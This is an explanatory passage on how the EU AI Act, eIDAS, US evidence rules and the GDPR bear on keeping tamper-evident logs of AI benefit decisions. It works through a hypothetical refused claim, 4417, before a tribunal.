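Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including helping a public authority decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 12 (current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its daily operation.

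Article 12 of the Act lists minimum log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must contain the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identities of the people who checked the result. For benefits decisions, the office could argue that a date, a claim number and the decision are enough, although nobody could replay a letter from them.

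It is also unclear whether the log has to cover the nightly updates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* quotes the definition of a substantial modification, a change that the system's original assessment did not plan for and that affects its compliance or purpose. If the office had planned for nightly updates, a single one would probably not count. But nobody could use a log without updates to notice when one went beyond the plan, so there is a good case for including them. Article 15 separately requires systems that keep learning to limit the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, but it does not require the operator to record each update.

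*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. On this reading, the office would also have to log how caseworkers reviewed the model's answers. That is reasonable given the Act's aim of traceability, but Article 12 does not explicitly require it.

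Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. An office that trains its own model is both. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise.

For the refusal of 3 March, the six-month minimum ends on 3 September, the day the claimant appeals. The office might argue that it could delete the entry that night. She could reply that no period shorter than the time allowed for appeals is appropriate for a system that decides benefits. Article 18 requires the provider to keep certain documents, including the technical documentation, for ten years. Its list doesn't mention logs or old weights, so an office could comply with it without keeping anything to replay.

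None of these articles protects the log against the office itself. Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, which doesn't cover a manager who has the right to edit the file.

Committing to a log can also create evidence against the operator. Brömme notes that providers of high-risk systems generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If a caseworker's warning is in a log that the office anchored on 3 March, the office cannot easily claim that it first saw the warning in June. This would help a regulator, but it gives some operators a reason not to commit voluntarily.

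### When the duties begin

The logging duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) moves the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems covered by the EU's product-safety laws have until 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

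The Act applies to systems already in service before the start date only if their design changes significantly after it, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the office refused claim 4417 on 3 March 2026, these articles did not require it to log anything, and it might be able to run the same system without such a log for another four years.

The recital on this exemption refers to changes in the design, and 184 updates by the same program probably leave the design as it was. The claimant could still argue that a model that changes every night is not the same system. Until the Act applies, the office's duties to keep records come mainly from national administrative law and data-protection law.

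### What a court presumes about timestamps and ledgers

The EU's eIDAS Regulation, which Regulation 2024/1183 amended, gives some electronic records a special status in court. They have to come from a qualified provider, meaning one that a national supervisory body has approved. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of laws, sets out these presumptions:

| Qualified service | What the court presumes | What the office could use it for |
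|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate, and the data has not changed | The day's root |
| Archive | The documents are intact and come from the stated source, for as long as the provider preserves them | Letters, records and salts |
| Ledger | The records are intact and in a unique, accurate chronological order | A series of roots |

A presumption puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. If R₈ has a qualified timestamp of 8 p.m. on 3 March, a party who says the office created R₈ in September has to show that the timestamp is wrong. The presumption covers only the 32 bytes of the root, so the tribunal still needs an inclusion proof to connect event 3 to the root, and probably an expert to explain the proof.

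A court cannot reject a timestamp or ledger merely because it is electronic or non-qualified, but a party relying on a non-qualified one has to prove that it is reliable. A public blockchain such as Ethereum is apparently non-qualified, because only qualified providers can create and manage a qualified ledger. An office that anchors its log on Ethereum may therefore be in a weaker legal position than one that buys a qualified timestamp, even if blockchain entries are harder to backdate.

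The detailed rules in the European Commission's *eIDAS - Qualified electronic ledgers* (2025) require a hash list or hash tree that uses SHA-256 or a hash function at least as strong. The user of the service must also sign or seal each record with a qualified certificate, which establishes where the record came from.

The presumption covers the order and integrity of the records in a qualified ledger, but not their truth or completeness. If staff log a false income, the ledger will preserve it, and the court will presume that nobody has changed it. The second server's claims could still be missing. The presumed order is the order of the records in the ledger, which can differ from the order of events at the office. The office could also submit two versions of its log for the same day, because a unique order only gives each version its own place in the sequence.

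### How US courts authenticate electronic records

US federal courts have no equivalent list of approved services. Since December 2017, Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a party to authenticate some electronic records with a written certificate instead of calling a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by a system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data that a qualified person has checked by digital identification, usually by comparing hashes.

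Such a certificate could come from the office's own technician, and the other side can challenge it. It establishes only that the record is what the party claims it is. The other side can still object that the record is irrelevant or hearsay (an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true).

A certificate under Rule 902(14) may also not reveal edits made before the file was copied. If staff changed the reason in August and an expert copied the file in September, the hashes of the file and the copy would still match. The expert would need a digest from March to detect the change, and an anchored log would supply one.

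Vermont goes further than the federal rules. Its statute on blockchain records creates a presumption that a properly certified record is authentic and that the date of its entry on the blockchain is correct. The statute expressly excludes any presumption that the contents are true, and the same limit applies in the EU.

Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, US courts can also sanction a party that should have preserved electronic information for a lawsuit but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, if nothing can replace it. The court may tell the jury to assume the lost information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. An office that says it lost a salt by accident would often escape the harshest penalty, so claimants should get their salts in March.

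### Erasing a record from an append-only log

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in some circumstances require an organisation to erase their data, but not where the organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. The office can therefore keep the record of claim 4417 during the appeal, but it may have to erase it when those reasons no longer apply.

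An append-only log has no way to remove an entry. The Commission's rules for ledgers define "finality" as the state in which nobody can modify or remove a record. The usual solution is to keep personal data in an ordinary database, where it can be deleted, and put only a commitment in the log.

| What the office puts in the log | What remains after it deletes everything else |
|---|---|
| The record itself | All the personal data |
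| A plain digest | A value that a neighbour can match by guessing |
| A salted digest | 32 bytes that nobody can connect to a person without the salt |
| An encrypted record | Unreadable data, unless somebody kept the key or later breaks the cipher |

In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, CNIL, the French data-protection authority, preferred commitments for recording personal data, followed by hashes made with a secret key and then encryption. It thought deleting the secret material could come close to the effect of erasure, but did not say this fully satisfies the law. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines of April 2025 advise against storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data-protection principles. The board treats hashed and encrypted personal data as still personal, and warns that an operator who did not plan for deletion might have to delete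 the whole blockchain.

A salted digest may be personal data for some holders and not for others. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it. The digest of event 3 is personal data for the office while it has the salt. A witness that has only the root of the whole log probably holds no personal data.

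Deleting the record and salt of event 3 leaves the leaf digest L₃ in the tree, so the inclusion proofs for the other seven events still work. The office can no longer show what event 3 contained, but the claimant can if she kept the record and its salt.

Deletion does more harm to a training replay. If the office erases one correction from 10 February, an auditor can no longer repeat that night's update and has to resume from the next checkpoint. The erased correction also still influences the weights. Before the deletion date, the office could have an auditor replay each night's update and sign the result, but the tribunal would then have to trust the auditor's report.

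An office could dishonestly claim that someone had asked it to erase a missing record, so it should log each deletion with the entry's number, the date and the legal ground. Yamakawa proposes three stages of retention: the operator first keeps the full content, then a recoverable form, and finally only the hash. A legal hold stops a record from moving to the next stage during a dispute. The draft requires operators to keep records for at least six months, two years or five years, depending on the level of the scheme. A hold at the office would have to begin as soon as the appeal arrives, because the Act's six-month minimum ends that day.

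### Draft standards and audit powers

Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and submission does not mean the IETF endorses it. Drafts expire after six months unless someone replaces them, and the individual drafts by Yamakawa and Sharif have both passed their printed expiry dates.

Sharif argues that a signed chain from the training data to the output supports Article 12 because it gives evidence of a model's whole lifecycle. The chain would help an auditor identify the model behind an answer. But Article 12 concerns events while a system operates, including signs of risk, and a signature on each output doesn't record a sign of risk such as a caseworker's warning. An operator can also comply with Article 12 without using the draft.

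SCITT, an IETF working group on supply-chain integrity, has more formal standing. In its design, an issuer signs a statement, and a log registers the statement and returns a receipt. The receipt shows that the log accepted the statement, but the statement can still be false. Yamakawa lists SCITT as one way to anchor an AI log and still cited its architecture as a draft in March 2026. The same month, iTeh's *March 2026* (2026) reported a new European specification, CEN/TS 18264, which sets policy and security requirements for ledger services in general, not for AI records.

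Audit laws do not always require anything an auditor could replay. New York City requires an independent bias audit of some automated hiring tools, in which the auditor compares selection rates between groups. The auditor needs past results or test data for this, but not the model's weights or seeds. In the EU, the AI Act requires outside assessment before release only for the biometric systems in Annex III, so the benefits office would assess its own model.

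The strongest powers belong to the AI Office, an EU body that supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and some others. It can order an operator to give access to a system and retain data, and can appoint outside auditors. Its inspectors can copy records and seal premises. An auditor with these powers could replay whatever the operator had kept, but the powers do not require an operator to record seeds or save old weights before an investigation starts. A national authority would supervise the benefits office and could demand the provider's logs under Article 21, but that article gives the claimant no such right.

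### Claim 4417 before the tribunal

Suppose that in September the office's file gives "form incomplete" as the reason for refusing claim 4417, but the claimant remembers a letter that said "income too high".

| | Ordinary log | Committed log | Committed log with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claimant** | The file contradicts her letter, if she kept it | The reason on file is not the one from 3 March | A lower income would have changed the answer |
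| **Office** | Its staff and backups support its account | Nobody has changed the entry since that evening | The March model gives this answer to the logged form |
| **Court** | Which evidence to believe | Whether anyone changed the entry later | Whether the rule in the model matches the law |

With an ordinary log, the tribunal can question staff and compare the file with backups and emails. Courts have long decided cases on evidence like this, and it may be enough. But it works badly for a claimant who has lost her letter, and for an honest office accused of editing the file, because the office can offer little except its own employees' testimony.

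With a committed log, the office produces the record, its salt and an inclusion proof, and the tribunal checks them against the root that received a qualified timestamp in March. If the committed reason is "income too high", somebody changed the file afterwards. If it is "form incomplete", nobody invented that reason in September, and the tribunal has to ask why the letter gave a different one. An honest office can answer a charge of tampering without relying on its staff's word. But the committed entry doesn't prove that her form really was incomplete, so she still needs her own copy of the form.

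Replay helps with the explanation she is entitled to. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that, under the GDPR, a company that makes an automated decision about a person must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A complex formula is not enough, but the company may be able to comply by showing how different personal data would have changed the result. If it objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or authority, which balances the company's interests against the person's. An auditor working for the tribunal could see the weights on the same basis.

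For claim 4417, the auditor can rerun the model with lower incomes until the answer changes. With one year of residence and the weights of 3 March, the model approves incomes up to 1,600 (0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6). After that night's update, the limit is about 1,778. The claimant, who earns 1,700, learns that she was 100 over the limit on the day she applied and would have been under it the next morning.

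Suppose the law grants the supplement to everyone with at least one year of residence and an income below 2,000. The log is intact, the form is accurate and the replay matches, but the refusal is unlawful because the model applied a limit of 1,600. The tribunal can overturn the refusal using only her form and the statute. The replay also shows that the error was in the model, so other people it refused that day may have a claim.
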